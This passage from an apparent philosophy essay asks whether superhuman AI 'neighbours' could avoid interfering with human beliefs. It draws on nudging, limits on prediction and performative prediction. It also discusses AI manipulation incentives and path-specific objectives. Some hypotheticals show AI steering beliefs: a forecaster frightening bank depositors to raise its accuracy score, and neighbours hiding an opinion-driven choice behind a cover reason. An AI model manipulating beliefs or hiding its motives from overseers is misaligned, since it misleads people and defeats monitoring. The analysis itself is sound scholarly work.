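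Suppose that 70 per cent of students would prefer salad after ten years with the salads at the front, but 70 per cent would prefer burgers after ten years with the burgers at the front. Either arrangement would give 70 per cent of students what they had come to want, so Carolyn cannot use the students' own standards to choose between the two.

Sunstein and Thaler saw part of the problem in 2003. In their longer article, they wrote that if the arrangement of options significantly affects what customers select, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". They also noticed that using the majority's choice to set the default would be circular if that choice depended on the default. In a 2017 reply to the economist Robert Sugden, Sunstein distinguishes cases where people already have clear preferences, or have trouble with self-control, from cases where the nudge itself constructs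 the preference. He accepts that the standard leaves several options open in the last kind of case.

Kniess thinks this leaves libertarian paternalists with a dilemma. They want to help people achieve their own ends without choosing those ends for them. If unavoidable influence on choices justifies steering people's means, then unavoidable influence on preferences also justifies steering their ends, and the theory is no longer libertarian. If unavoidable influence does not justify steering ends, it does not justify steering means either, and the theory loses its most original argument.

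Sunstein has described the effect on people's ends as modest, but Kniess doubts that it is modest in every case. Schools that offer religious education must decide whether children attend by default or only if they opt in, and the decision can affect what the children come to care about. Sarah Conly, another defender of paternalism, argues that people's deepest ends stay stable when a choice is presented differently. That may be true over short periods, but Kniess points to evidence that political systems influence even people's support for democracy.

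Someone might answer that a preference can deserve respect even if pressure produced it. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes Holt, who has never wanted children but has one to escape penalties imposed by society and a partner. Raising the child transforms Holt. The essay argues that preferences formed under unjust pressure can sometimes still support effective consent. If that is right, other people should take Holt's present wishes seriously. But this would not show that the pressure was justified, and the case doesn't help a society decide which preferences to encourage.

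Kniess's own solution uses John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things such as health and wealth that people want whatever else they want. Where preferences are easy to shape, governments should shape them in ways that give people more of these goods, and democratic debate should settle conflicts between them. Some beliefs might qualify as similar goods. Almost everyone is better off knowing which mushrooms are poisonous, for example, but it is much less plausible that everyone needs the same belief about God, whatever their aims.

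Judging influence by people's own judgement works even worse for belief than for food. Students can eat salad every day and still prefer burgers, but people who hold a belief think it is true. If the neighbours argued people out of their religion, those people would say they had escaped an error, and converts would say they had found the truth. Nearly all successful persuasion would therefore pass if people judged it afterwards. Using their earlier judgement instead would bring back the historical baseline and its problems.

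### Nudges as reasons

Much of this criticism assumes that nudges bypass people's reasoning, but Neil Levy argued in 2019 that they address it. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, reports Levy's view that nudges make considerations salient and dispose people to give them the weight they deserve. Defaults may be an example. Thaler and Sunstein observe that many employees seem to see a default pension plan as having some legitimacy, perhaps because they suppose that someone thought about what would suit most people. An employee who knows little about pensions, and thinks her employer knows more, has a reason to accept the default.

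Parmer is sympathetic but thinks Levy has to say more about how the mechanisms work. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy treats such cases as misfires, and Parmer replies that nobody can tell a misfire from normal operation without knowing what the mechanism is supposed to do.

In Parmer's own account, nudges work through the rules of thumb that people use to decide. Someone who picks up an apple near the entrance may be following the rule of taking the first thing that is good enough. This rule is often sensible, and she can drop it when she sees a better way to decide. But a designer who knows people follow it can place his own product by the entrance and use their good sense for his own purposes. Parmer thinks this is a form of manipulation that critics have neglected.

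If Levy is right, defenders of nudging can answer the charge that it bypasses reason. A rule of non-interference would still face a problem, because honest and excellent arguments can also change what people believe. The problem gets worse as whoever sets the default becomes more capable. Suppose the neighbours published a list of the world's religions and put one first. Readers who thought the order was deliberate would have reason to wonder what the neighbours knew.

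### The size of the effects

An unavoidable influence may be large or small. In 2014, Grill thought it was arguably too early to say how far nudges could change outcomes outside the laboratory. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos published better evidence in 2022 in *RCTs to Scale*. They gathered 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two large American "nudge units", which design and test nudges for government agencies. On average, the units' nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

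DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse. Journals are more likely to publish a trial that found a large effect, and small trials find large effects by chance more often. Most of the rest reflects differences in the nudges. Few of the government trials changed a default, for instance, and defaults can be unusually powerful. The 37-point rise in pension enrolment is about 26 times the nudge units' average.

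A dispute over another set of studies followed a similar course. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), combined more than 400 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as small to medium. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and got a corrected estimate of 0.04, with a range of plausible values that reached zero. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

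These results weaken the inevitability argument. If the typical arrangement hardly matters, Carolyn's display still influences some students, but she has less reason to design it and her critics have less reason to object. Even so, an average effect of 1.4 percentage points in a population of 100 million amounts to 1.4 million people. The figures are also a poor guide to superhuman neighbours, because they describe what human officials achieved, often with letters and reminders, and mostly measure behaviour, which may change without any change in beliefs.

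### From the cafeteria to superhuman neighbours

The neighbours share part of Carolyn's predicament. If they translate a city's foreign news, they have to put some story first, and readers may think it more important because of its position. If Grill is right that a familiar arrangement needs as much justification as a new one, they cannot escape responsibility by keeping yesterday's order. So influence from surroundings is unavoidable here too, at least for some beliefs.

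Line 6 does not carry over so easily. Carolyn's job is to serve students, so it is natural to say that she should choose the display that is best for them. The neighbours act largely for their own ends, and they move their installations uphill to keep their equipment dry. Showing that they should instead choose the location that would do most for the town's beliefs would require a separate argument that they owe the town this help. Their independence also limits the objection to design, because neighbours who only want dry equipment are not trying to impose their will on anyone. But they may sometimes gain from human error, which would give them a motive to mislead that Thaler and Sunstein's well-meaning director lacks.

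People also cannot opt out of a belief the way they can opt out of a nudge. Nudging seems mild because, as Thaler and Sunstein stress, a customer who dislikes the arrangement can walk past the fruit and take a dessert. A townsperson who sees the installations on the hill can decide not to evacuate, but she cannot simply decide to go on thinking that a flood is unlikely. She could avoid the influence by not looking, but she would have to know in advance what not to look at.

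Finally, Carolyn's job gives her the authority to arrange the food. Law & Liberty's *The Paternal State and the Police State* objects that the customers in the school example are children, over whom a school has something like a parent's role, so the case shows little about adults. Grill's defence of intentional design likewise applies only to agents with a right to shape the environment, and he notes that not just anyone may paint the public bins yellow. The neighbours may have such a right over their own buildings, but nobody has given them one over the order in which a city hears its news, and acting as translators does not by itself give them one.

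People also have ways to correct someone like Carolyn. Sunstein and Thaler note that a cafeteria with competitors will lose customers if its food is healthy but tastes terrible. Public officials are harder to correct. In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) says that he and Cosma Shalizi object to nudging less because it coerces people than because it provides little feedback from them. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* examines the related charge that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control, and so add to a government's unchecked power over them. Voters can at least remove a government they distrust, and a school board can dismiss Carolyn, but the neighbours are permanent and no electorate or school board hired them.

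## Whether accurate prediction removes the difference between acting and leaving alone

Critics of nudging say that Carolyn has to influence what students eat but does not have to design the influence, since she could leave the display alone. Ivanković and Moles reply that leaving it alone does not avoid the problem if she can predict its effects. In their version of the case, she manages a single cafeteria and can predict what customers will choose under every display she could use, including the current one. A customer who has read about such displays in a magazine accuses her of manipulating him. She answers that she had to choose some display, and that she would have known roughly how any of them would influence her customers' choices.

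Naïve Bill, another manager, has spent a week at Heuristics School and can predict the effect of only one display. If he uses it, the customer has a fair complaint, because Bill could have put the food out in a way whose effects he did not know. James takes over after a protest gets Carolyn sacked. By then, staff who know nothing about behaviour have happened to put up nearly the same display as hers. James knows as much as Carolyn, foresees what the display will do, and happily leaves it there. He has changed nothing, but Ivanković and Moles think the customer has no more and no less reason to complain about him than about Carolyn.

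### Control over effects

The argument uses two senses of control. All three managers control the display itself, because each can move the food. Control over the display's effects also requires knowing what those effects will be. Bill has it only when he applies his one lesson, whereas Carolyn and James have it whatever they do. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. A manager controls the effects of a display if she can change it and can reliably predict what people would choose under each alternative, including the present display.
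2. Such a manager has to settle on some display, and she controls the effects of whichever one she settles on.
3. So she cannot avoid this control, and she does nothing wrong merely by having it.
4. She could cause or prevent each effect, so she is accountable for the effects she allows as well as for those she brings about.
5. So it makes little moral difference whether she keeps the display or changes it.
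6. What remains open to judgement is the content of the influence, meaning what the display leads people to choose.

Line 6 does not imply that Carolyn should promote health. Thaler and Sunstein argued that because influence is inevitable, those who exert it have a duty to make people better off. Ivanković and Moles claim only that being "untouched" does not count in a display's favour. The customer may still object that Carolyn is promoting the wrong food.

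If the argument extends to belief, it raises a new problem for a rule of non-interference. Even if the rule made clear which conduct counts as leaving people alone, there would be no reason to prefer that conduct when its effects are predictable. People could complain about what their neighbours had led them to believe, but not about the fact that their neighbours had influenced their beliefs.

Ivanković and Moles argue that designed influence is not always stronger than accidental influence, since a thoughtless display can make desserts harder to resist than a careful one does. This is a good argument about cafeterias, where most nudges are weak, but it is less reassuring about a superhuman mind, which could presumably design something more persuasive than any accident.

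### How much the manager has to know

Ivanković and Moles set the standard of prediction fairly low. Carolyn needs "a fairly good idea" of what each display will do, which means at least a good record of predicting which food it will promote most and which it will hold back most. She can make occasional mistakes, and she doesn't have to put a number on anything or predict what individuals will do. A casino's designers can arrange the floor so that most gamblers lose money over time, without knowing who will pull which lever.

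Someone with only a few options can be in Carolyn's position without being an expert. A prison warden who has only red and green paint, and good evidence that red makes inmates aggressive and green calms them, is in that position without knowing any other psychology. But someone who can predict the effects of most displays, but not all, does not face the same necessity, because she can still choose one whose effects she doesn't know.

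Ivanković and Moles claim only that some cases are like this, and their best examples are defaults and cafeterias. They mention AI in a note, saying it might one day make human choice architects unnecessary. The application to superhuman neighbours is therefore an inference from their argument.

It seems to follow that minds far better than humans at prediction should meet this low standard more often than any cafeteria manager. If they know how each possible site for a factory would change a town's view of them, they cannot excuse the result by saying that they left the town's opinions alone. James could make the same excuse about the food. As their forecasts improved, fewer of their omissions would be innocent, whereas a human builder who chose the same site without knowing its effect would not be to blame.

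But superhuman neighbours have far more options over the next century than a warden with two tins of paint, and the argument requires them to predict the effects of every option, including restraint. They are most clearly in Carolyn's position when a decision is narrow and its effects come soon.

### Chaos, and steering without prediction

Some things may be unpredictable however clever the predictor is. Heninger and Johnson argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten they are worse than a guess from historical records. Better measurement helps little. If the error doubles every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days.

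Heninger and Johnson show that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though they can also behave regularly. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they say its effect on the brain as a whole is partly an unsolved question. They also note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its course is not. Carolyn needs only statistics, so this sort of chaos would still leave the neighbours in her position. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Opinion over a century may be one of these, since a chance event can start a religion that half the population later follows.

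Readers who commented on the essay objected that controlling something is easier than predicting it. An expert pinball player cannot say where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it in parts of the table where the flippers can reach it. Another reader agreed, but added that this works only while the player keeps intervening.

Permanent neighbours could intervene indefinitely, and neither the essay nor the comments draw out what follows from this. Suppose the neighbours could use constant small corrections to bring support for a policy to within a point of 60 per cent in thirty years. Without corrections, support might end up anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent. The neighbours could then predict the result of acting but not the result of leaving people alone, which would put them in Bill's position. Ivanković and Moles's own reasoning implies that people would have a fair complaint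 if the neighbours used what they knew. Chaos would therefore restore the moral difference between acting and leaving alone, at least over long periods.

### Several minds predicting one another

There may also be several superhuman neighbours. What people come to believe would then depend on how these neighbours respond to each other, and there are proofs that such agents cannot all predict one another.

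Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes a predictor only by how someone sets it up and the yes-or-no answer it then gives. His first theorem is that every predictor faces some question it cannot be sure of answering correctly. One example is whether its own answer will be "no", since either answer is wrong. His second theorem concerns two predictors, Bob and Alice, where setting up one puts no limit on how the other can be set up. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice will answer "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be mistaken. This holds however much computing power they have, even in a finite universe without chaos.

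These results rule out a guarantee of being right about everything, but they do not show that anyone would often be wrong about a town's view of a new factory. Carolyn only needs to be right about a few displays most of the time.

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) comes closer to her standard because its result covers approximate prediction. Foster and Young study repeated games between perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. They prove that in some of these games, no learning rule allows the players to learn to predict their opponents, even roughly. For a positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of an action differs substantially from the true one. A player who forms a prediction acts on it, and the opponent sees the action and may change course, which makes the prediction wrong. The result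 assumes that players learn only from each other's observed actions, so neighbours who could inspect each other's plans might avoid the problem.

The machine learning paper *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies a setting in which several agents try to predict the same outcome, such as a price, and their predictions also move it. If each agent adjusts its model in small enough steps, the group converges on stable and optimal predictions. But for any fixed step size, however small, the system can become chaotic once the agents' combined influence on the outcome is large enough, and adding more agents can bring this about.

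Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, take account of who influences whom. For each pair of learners, they record how far a change by one can move the other's best response. From these values they calculate the factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance each round in the long run. Suppose there are two neighbours, and a one-point change in either's forecast moves the other's by half a point. The factor is 0.5, so a one-point disturbance shrinks to about 0.001 points after ten rounds. If each one-point change instead moves the other forecast by 1.2 points, the disturbance grows to about 6.2 points over the same period.

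Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, under their assumptions, repeated retraining always leads to a single stable equilibrium when the factor is below one. For factors above one, they construct systems in which every learner that relies on its own local information keeps incurring losses for a long time, whatever method it uses. They do not show that every system with a factor above one fails this way.

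For a rule of non-interference, it matters what each neighbour can know about the effects of its own restraint. If one neighbour stops commenting on politics, others may comment more, and the first may be unable to foresee the result. It could then truthfully say that it did not know what its silence would do, which James could not say about the display. A group that pooled its information and plans would lose that excuse.

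### People who react to a forecast

People also change their behaviour when they learn what others expect of them. In one of Ivanković and Moles's examples, Carolyn wants to promote a vegan dish to customers who mostly eat meat. If she gives it the most prominent place, they may notice and resist, so she chooses the second most prominent. Their resistance does not make her prediction wrong because she has already taken it into account.

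Her task is easier because she keeps her forecasts to herself. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate the forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, with no sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true when published. Suppose that publishing a forecast p for a policy's share of support leads to an actual share of 0.7 − 0.4p, because some people side with the underdog. A forecast of 0.6 would then be wrong, since actual support would be 0.46, but a forecast of 0.5 would come true.

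A town could still make every published forecast false if most people supported the policy whenever the forecast was for a minority in favour, and opposed it whenever the forecast was for a majority. But the neighbours could privately predict what people would do after any given announcement, so the town's contrariness alone would not remove the neighbours from Carolyn's position.

The opposite case, in which people follow the forecast, is more troubling. Suppose that forecasting 30 per cent support for a policy would produce 30 per cent support, and forecasting 70 per cent would produce 70. Either forecast would be accurate, so the neighbours cannot use accuracy to choose between them, yet their choice decides whether the policy has majority support.

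Rewarding predictors for accuracy can even encourage them to mislead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a predictor's error into its error on people as they were before the prediction and the change in error caused by the prediction's effect on them. A predictor can reduce the first part through ordinary learning and the second by steering people towards more predictable behaviour. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost surely does not come true as stated.

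An invented case shows how this happens. If the neighbours announce that a bank will fail with probability p, depositors react, and the probability of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. Only an announcement of 0.5 matches the probability it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.25. An announcement of 1 makes the probability of failure 0.9 and has an expected squared error of 0.1. Neighbours who cared only about their score would therefore rather frighten depositors by announcing 1 than announce 0.5.

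People's reactions to forecasts therefore make prediction harder in some cases, but in others they give more control to whoever publishes the forecast. Keeping forecasts secret would help only partly, because people can infer a forecast from the forecaster's behaviour, as the townspeople did when the installations moved uphill.

### Acts and omissions

Even if the neighbours can predict everything relevant, people may deny that allowing a change in belief is as bad as causing it. Suppose a storm brings down a tree across the path to a shrine. Fewer pilgrims come, and the faith will fade from the valley within a generation. The neighbours foresee this and could clear the path in a minute, but they leave the tree where it is. In the next valley, other neighbours fell a tree across a similar path, with the same result. On Ivanković and Moles's view, there is little moral difference between the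 two groups. A defender of the distinction will say that only the second group interfered and that the first merely declined to help.

Ivanković and Moles take no position on whether acts and omissions differ morally in general. They say that when effects are predictable, any difference is too small to matter in cases like theirs, because a knowledgeable manager is accountable for what she allows.

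But someone can be accountable for a result without having interfered. A man who sees a lost wallet on the pavement and walks past may have to explain why he did nothing, but he has not stolen it. The neighbours in the first valley may likewise owe the pilgrims an explanation without having interfered with their faith. Line 4 of the argument can therefore be true while a rule of non-interference still distinguishes between the two valleys. The rule would leave open what the neighbours ought to do about the tree.

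Treating omissions as interference would also make the rule extremely demanding, because minds that could speak to everyone would be responsible for nearly every mistaken belief they could have corrected.

The distinction between acting and leaving alone doesn't help when every option is an act. Ivanković and Moles think their argument is strongest for environments made from scratch, such as a new building or a new regulation that needs a default. Neighbours deciding where to put a new factory have no existing factory to leave alone. They could decline to build, but that may not always be realistic. For neighbours who already run a city's power supply, it is hard to say what declining would be.

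### Intended and foreseen effects

Even when every option is an act, a defender of non-interference can distinguish neighbours who choose a site because it will change people's minds from those who choose it for its soil and merely foresee the change. Ivanković and Moles suspect that this difference, too, matters little when the forecast is reliable. In their example, a manager puts iron-supplemented food in a prominent place, which will benefit most customers but could badly harm anyone with hemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. If she can foresee the harm, she is accountable for it even though she did not want it. They also quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's remark that "intentionality is forced, in a sense" once behavioural science reveals how choices respond.

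They find further support in Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiments, in which people often judged a harm that someone merely foresaw as if he had intended it. But they acknowledge that people usually did not judge foreseen benefits this way. This asymmetry is a bigger problem for belief than for food. If a new factory predictably weakens a town's religion, believers will see a harm and atheists may see a benefit. The two groups might then disagree about whether the neighbours meant to weaken it, even if they agreed on every fact about how the neighbours chose the site. The experiments also show only how people attribute intention, not whether intention matters.

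Ivanković and Moles leave open one exception: intention might affect whether an act is permissible when someone uses harm to one person as the means to a good result. None of their examples has that structure, but some conduct towards belief does. Neighbours who weaken a religion so that its followers will sell them sacred land are using the change of belief as a means. If they build a factory that weakens the religion, and would have built it even without that effect, the change of belief is a side effect.

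*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen 2022) defends intentional influence without denying that it differs from unintentional influence. People who arrange choices contribute to what others choose whether or not they mean to, so they may consider what they are contributing to. Pedersen argues that this decision often falls within their legitimate sphere of control and does not replace anyone else's judgement with theirs. On this view, a shopkeeper may keep cigarettes out of sight because she does not want to help sell them. The same reasoning would let the neighbours avoid a site that would help a policy they think unjust. This reasoning is easier to accept for one shopkeeper among many than for neighbours with unchecked power, whose contribution might decide every vote.

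### Tossing a coin

The neighbours could try to give up control by leaving some decisions to chance. Suppose they need one of two sites, which cost the same and suit them equally well. Support for a certain policy would be 55 per cent if they built at the northern site and 45 per cent if they built at the southern one. They toss a fair coin to choose.

Because of the toss, nobody can say that the neighbours picked the site to get the policy passed or defeated, and they could not have predicted which result the town would get. This puts them in a better position than Carolyn, because they know the odds but do not control the outcome. The toss also has no downside for them here, whereas ignoring a flood forecast would risk their equipment.

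But deciding by coin toss does not leave opinion alone. Support will end up ten points higher or lower depending on how the coin lands, and if it stood at 52 per cent beforehand, neither site would keep it there. Someone also chose which sites to include in the toss. Suppose a third, western site would cost the same and bring support down to 30 per cent.

| Sites in the draw | Average support | Chance of majority support |
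|---|---|---|
| Northern and southern | 50 per cent | 1 in 2 |
| Northern, southern and western | 43.3 per cent | 1 in 3 |
| Southern and western | 37.5 per cent | None |

Even if each draw is fair, whoever selects the sites can make a majority impossible before the draw takes place. To avoid being accused of this, the neighbours would need a rule for including sites that doesn't depend on belief, such as including every site below a certain cost. They would also need to justify the odds, since a draw between the first two sites could give one of them a 90% chance.

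Repeating the coin toss restores some of the predictability that a single toss removes. If the neighbours toss separately for each of a thousand similar towns, they still cannot predict the result in any one town, but average support will almost certainly be within half a point of 50 per cent. Permanent neighbours would make a great many such decisions. Ivanković and Moles require only group-level prediction for control, so by their definition the neighbours would control the overall result even though a coin decided each case.

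Ivanković and Moles also raise practical objections to randomising. A random design for a park is hard to imagine, and a doctor who has to describe a treatment cannot easily randomise her words. A fully random choice may also produce something dangerous, such as the display that harms people with hemochromatosis. A manager who removes the dangerous displays first has already considered their effects, and Ivanković and Moles ask why she should not then remove the useless ones too. One answer is that preventing serious harm needs less justification than promoting a particular choice, so she has a reason to stop after removing the dangerous displays. The neighbours could use that answer only if there were agreement about which beliefs are seriously harmful.

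### Leaving belief out of the reasons

The neighbours could also decline control by ignoring effects on belief when they decide what to do. They would choose the cheaper or more productive site, whatever people would then think. This defines non-interference by motive. Neighbours interfere when they do something because of how it will change beliefs, and any other effect they have on beliefs is only influence.

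The definition needs an account of what counts as a motive in a machine. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A system has an incentive to change someone if the change would raise its reward in training, though it may never learn to act on that incentive. It has intent if its behaviour results from something like planning to change the person to serve an objective.

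Incentives are easier to study formally. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive using a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has such an incentive over people's opinions if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through their opinions to its reward. If opinions do not affect the reward, the agent has no such incentive, even when every optimal policy changes them as a side effect.

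*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train agents that breaks this chain. It divides the world into ordinary parts and *delicate* parts. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what a good state for it would be and deliberate action could easily damage it. The paper suggests political beliefs as an example. The agent scores each action only by its effects through the ordinary parts. To calculate those effects, it gives the delicate parts the values they would have had if it had taken some default action.

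Suppose the northern site's output would earn the neighbours 20 units and the southern site's 21, and that they would also gain one unit for each percentage point of support for the policy. If they count everything, the northern site is worth 20 + 55 = 75 and the southern site 21 + 45 = 66, so they build in the north. With a path-specific objective, they might hold support at 50 in both calculations. The northern site then scores 70 and the southern site 71, so they build in the south. They give up a gain of 9 units because it would have come through people's opinions.

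### Why side effects remain

Support for the policy still ends up at 45 per cent. The neighbours did not aim at that figure, but their choice caused it. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method removes the agent's incentive to control the delicate part of the world but does not stop the agent from changing it. They distinguish this method from those that try to avoid influence or keep things constant.

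They tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Training with a path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy. But considerable drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some. Accurate recommendations increased the drift in one respect, because they kept showing users the same favourite topics.

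The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically amid influences from many directions. That assumption looks weaker if a few superhuman systems supply most of the influences. They also describe a case where stability fails because the content that most interests a user happens to radicalise him.

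In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way and earns 1. But if it pushes the person in through a random slip, it then takes the short path. Neighbours designed this way would not spread a false rumour to get rid of a critic, but they would take advantage of a rumour they had started by mistake.

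The neighbours would also have no reason to issue warnings. A flood warning saves lives only by changing what people believe, so an objective that excludes every effect that passes through belief gives the warning no value. If warning people takes any effort, the neighbours will stay silent. Designers could leave beliefs about danger outside the protected part, but they would then have to decide which beliefs count. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is an ethical question.

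Any definition by motive is also hard to monitor. Ivanković and Moles cite Grill's observation that officials could be told to ignore behavioural effects, but it would be hard to check whether they had. If a hundred sites differ in cost by less than 1 per cent, neighbours who secretly care about opinion can nearly always find a respectable reason for choosing the one they want. The objective they were trained on would be better evidence than their stated reasons, if people could inspect and understand it.

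### The baseline inside the objective

The path-specific calculation relies on an estimate, in this case 50 per cent support. Farquhar and colleagues call the assumed course of the delicate part its "natural" distribution and suggest three ways to estimate it. Designers can work out what would happen under a trustworthy default policy, apply a rule for how such things usually develop, or hold the delicate part at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. In the recommender experiment, their default policy chose articles at random.

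Holding beliefs at their present value and defaulting to doing nothing both resemble baselines that have already caused problems. The first gives a historical baseline that starts today, so it includes all the neighbours' earlier influence. The second gives the inaction baseline, which leaves open what counts as doing nothing.

The choice of a fixed figure for support made no difference in the calculation for the two sites, because any figure would have added the same amount to both totals. It matters when the value of an action depends on what people believe. Suppose that only supporters of the policy will buy what the northern site produces, so that it earns 0.4 units for each percentage point of support, while the southern site earns 20 whatever people think. If the designers take natural support to be 40 per cent, the northern site scores 16 and the neighbours build in the south. If they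 take it to be 60 per cent, the northern site scores 24 and the neighbours build there. Two groups of designers could therefore both remove the motive to change opinion, yet choose figures that lead the neighbours to build at different sites and shift the town's opinions in opposite directions.

The baseline has to meet fewer requirements here than in a rule that measures influence. Farquhar and colleagues require only that it not depend on the action the agent is now choosing, so that the agent cannot gain by shifting it. It can reflect the neighbours' past actions, and it need not describe beliefs worth protecting, because nobody is trying to keep people's beliefs at the baseline. A baseline of 50 per cent could therefore work even if it were a poor estimate of what people would have thought in the neighbours' absence, although a poor estimate might lead the neighbours to build a factory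 whose products nobody wants.

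## Non-interference as a matter of degree

Superhuman neighbours who say nothing about a flood still lower a town's estimate of the danger, and if they choose a factory site without considering public opinion, their choice still changes that opinion. On the degree view, they need only interfere less, but it is not obvious what "less" means when everything they could do interferes to some extent.

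### Flat pavements

The philosopher Peter Unger raised a similar puzzle in the 1970s. He classed "flat" as an absolute term because a flat surface is one that is "not at all bumpy" (Hauptli 2013, *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*). Almost every surface has some bumps, so hardly anything is flat. Unger argued in the same way that hardly anyone is certain of anything, and so people know hardly anything.

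If "non-interfering" means "not at all interfering", on Unger's treatment no permanent neighbour is non-interfering. This supports the incoherence view less than it seems to, because "not at all bumpy" is a clear description even if nothing fits it, and a desk still comes closer to it than a pavement does. If "non-interfering" worked the same way, the claim that the neighbours had left people alone would be meaningful but always false.

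Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, describes how Unger would win the argument in conversation. You say the pavement is flat, and Unger gets you to agree that your desk is flatter. Nothing can be flatter than something flat, so you have to withdraw your claim about the pavement. Lewis accepts that "flat" is absolute in this sense, but objects that Unger has changed the standard of precision. By the standard in force when you spoke, the bumps in the pavement were too small to count, so what you said was true enough. Raising the standard does not mean the lower one was mistaken. "France is hexagonal" is likewise acceptable in some conversations and not in others.

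Lewis's treatment suits a rule better than Unger's does, because a rule has to separate compliant conduct from violations. By an ordinary standard, a town can truly say that the neighbours left last year's election alone, even if a warehouse they built changed a few votes. A critic who mentions the warehouse raises the standard but does not refute the town's claim. According to Whereof One Can Speak's *Philosophical Relativity by Peter Unger*, Unger later came to think that neither the strict reading of "flat" nor the relaxed one is better. Ludlow rejects the widespread assumption that the strict reading is the core meaning.

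However, a conversational standard would be dangerous in a rule. Lewis observes that if someone says something true only by a lower standard and nobody objects, the standard falls, though less smoothly than it rises. Neighbours could intervene slightly more in each election, say each time that they had left it alone, and lower the standard if nobody objected. A rule would therefore have to state its standard in advance.

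Flatness and non-interference also differ in a more basic way. Lewis's standard sets how large a bump may be before a surface no longer counts as flat. Everyone measures bumps from the same plane, but people disagree about the baseline for measuring interference. Lewis answers the complaint that some influence always remains, but this does not settle which changes in belief count as departures from the baseline.

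### Scales without a zero

People can compare things on a scale without knowing its true zero. Long before anyone knew of absolute zero, people could correctly say that Tuesday was hotter than Monday, and with a thermometer they could say by how many degrees. They needed a true zero only for statements such as "twice as hot". Similarly, people might be able to rank the neighbours' policies by how much they interfere without knowing what zero interference would be, though the analogy may not hold.

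But if interference is a distance from a baseline, it is more like discomfort than heat, because the baseline determines which of two actions interferes more. Suppose one room is at 15 degrees and another at 23. The second is hotter wherever the scale puts zero, but which room is less comfortable depends on the ideal temperature. If the ideal is 18 degrees, the cold room is closer to it, and if it is 20, the warm room is.

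The same reversal can happen with belief. Suppose a town is debating whether a planned canal is worth its cost. Without the neighbours, 30 per cent of people would think so. The neighbours have long translated the town's foreign news, including reports of successful canals elsewhere, and under this customary conduct 60 per cent think so. Under policy 1, the neighbours would stop translating anything about canals, and support would settle at 45 per cent. Under policy 2, they would keep translating and also publish a survey of the route, and support would settle at 65 per cent.

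| | Share in favour | Distance from 30 per cent | Distance from 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 45 per cent | 15 points | 15 points |
| Policy 2 | 65 per cent | 35 points | 5 points |

Policy 1 interferes less if the baseline is a world without the neighbours, but policy 2 interferes less if the baseline is the neighbours' customary conduct. The ranking reverses at 55 per cent, halfway between the two policies' results, so policy 1 interferes less for any baseline below that and policy 2 for any baseline above it. Ranking policies by distance therefore still requires a baseline, though a rough one may be enough. People who disagreed about whether the baseline was 30 or 50 per cent would still agree that policy 1 interferes less.

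Some comparisons hold even under the larger disagreement. If the neighbours ran a propaganda campaign that raised support to 80 per cent, the result would be 50 points from one baseline and 20 from the other. Both policies in the table leave support closer to each baseline. Lewis says that we may call a vague sentence true if it is true wherever we draw the line. By that test, it is true that the campaign interferes more than policy 1 or policy 2, and neither true nor false that policy 1 interferes more than policy 2. This answers the charge that a rule of non-interference cannot distinguish silence from propaganda, provided that people can agree on a range of reasonable baselines. If that range included 90 per cent, the campaign would interfere least by that baseline, and the test would no longer count it as interfering more than the two policies.

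The degree view would be stronger if interference had some feature that could be measured without a baseline, as loudness can. We can tell which of two machines is louder without knowing how quiet the street would have been without them. Several features of influence look promising.

### Speed and reversibility

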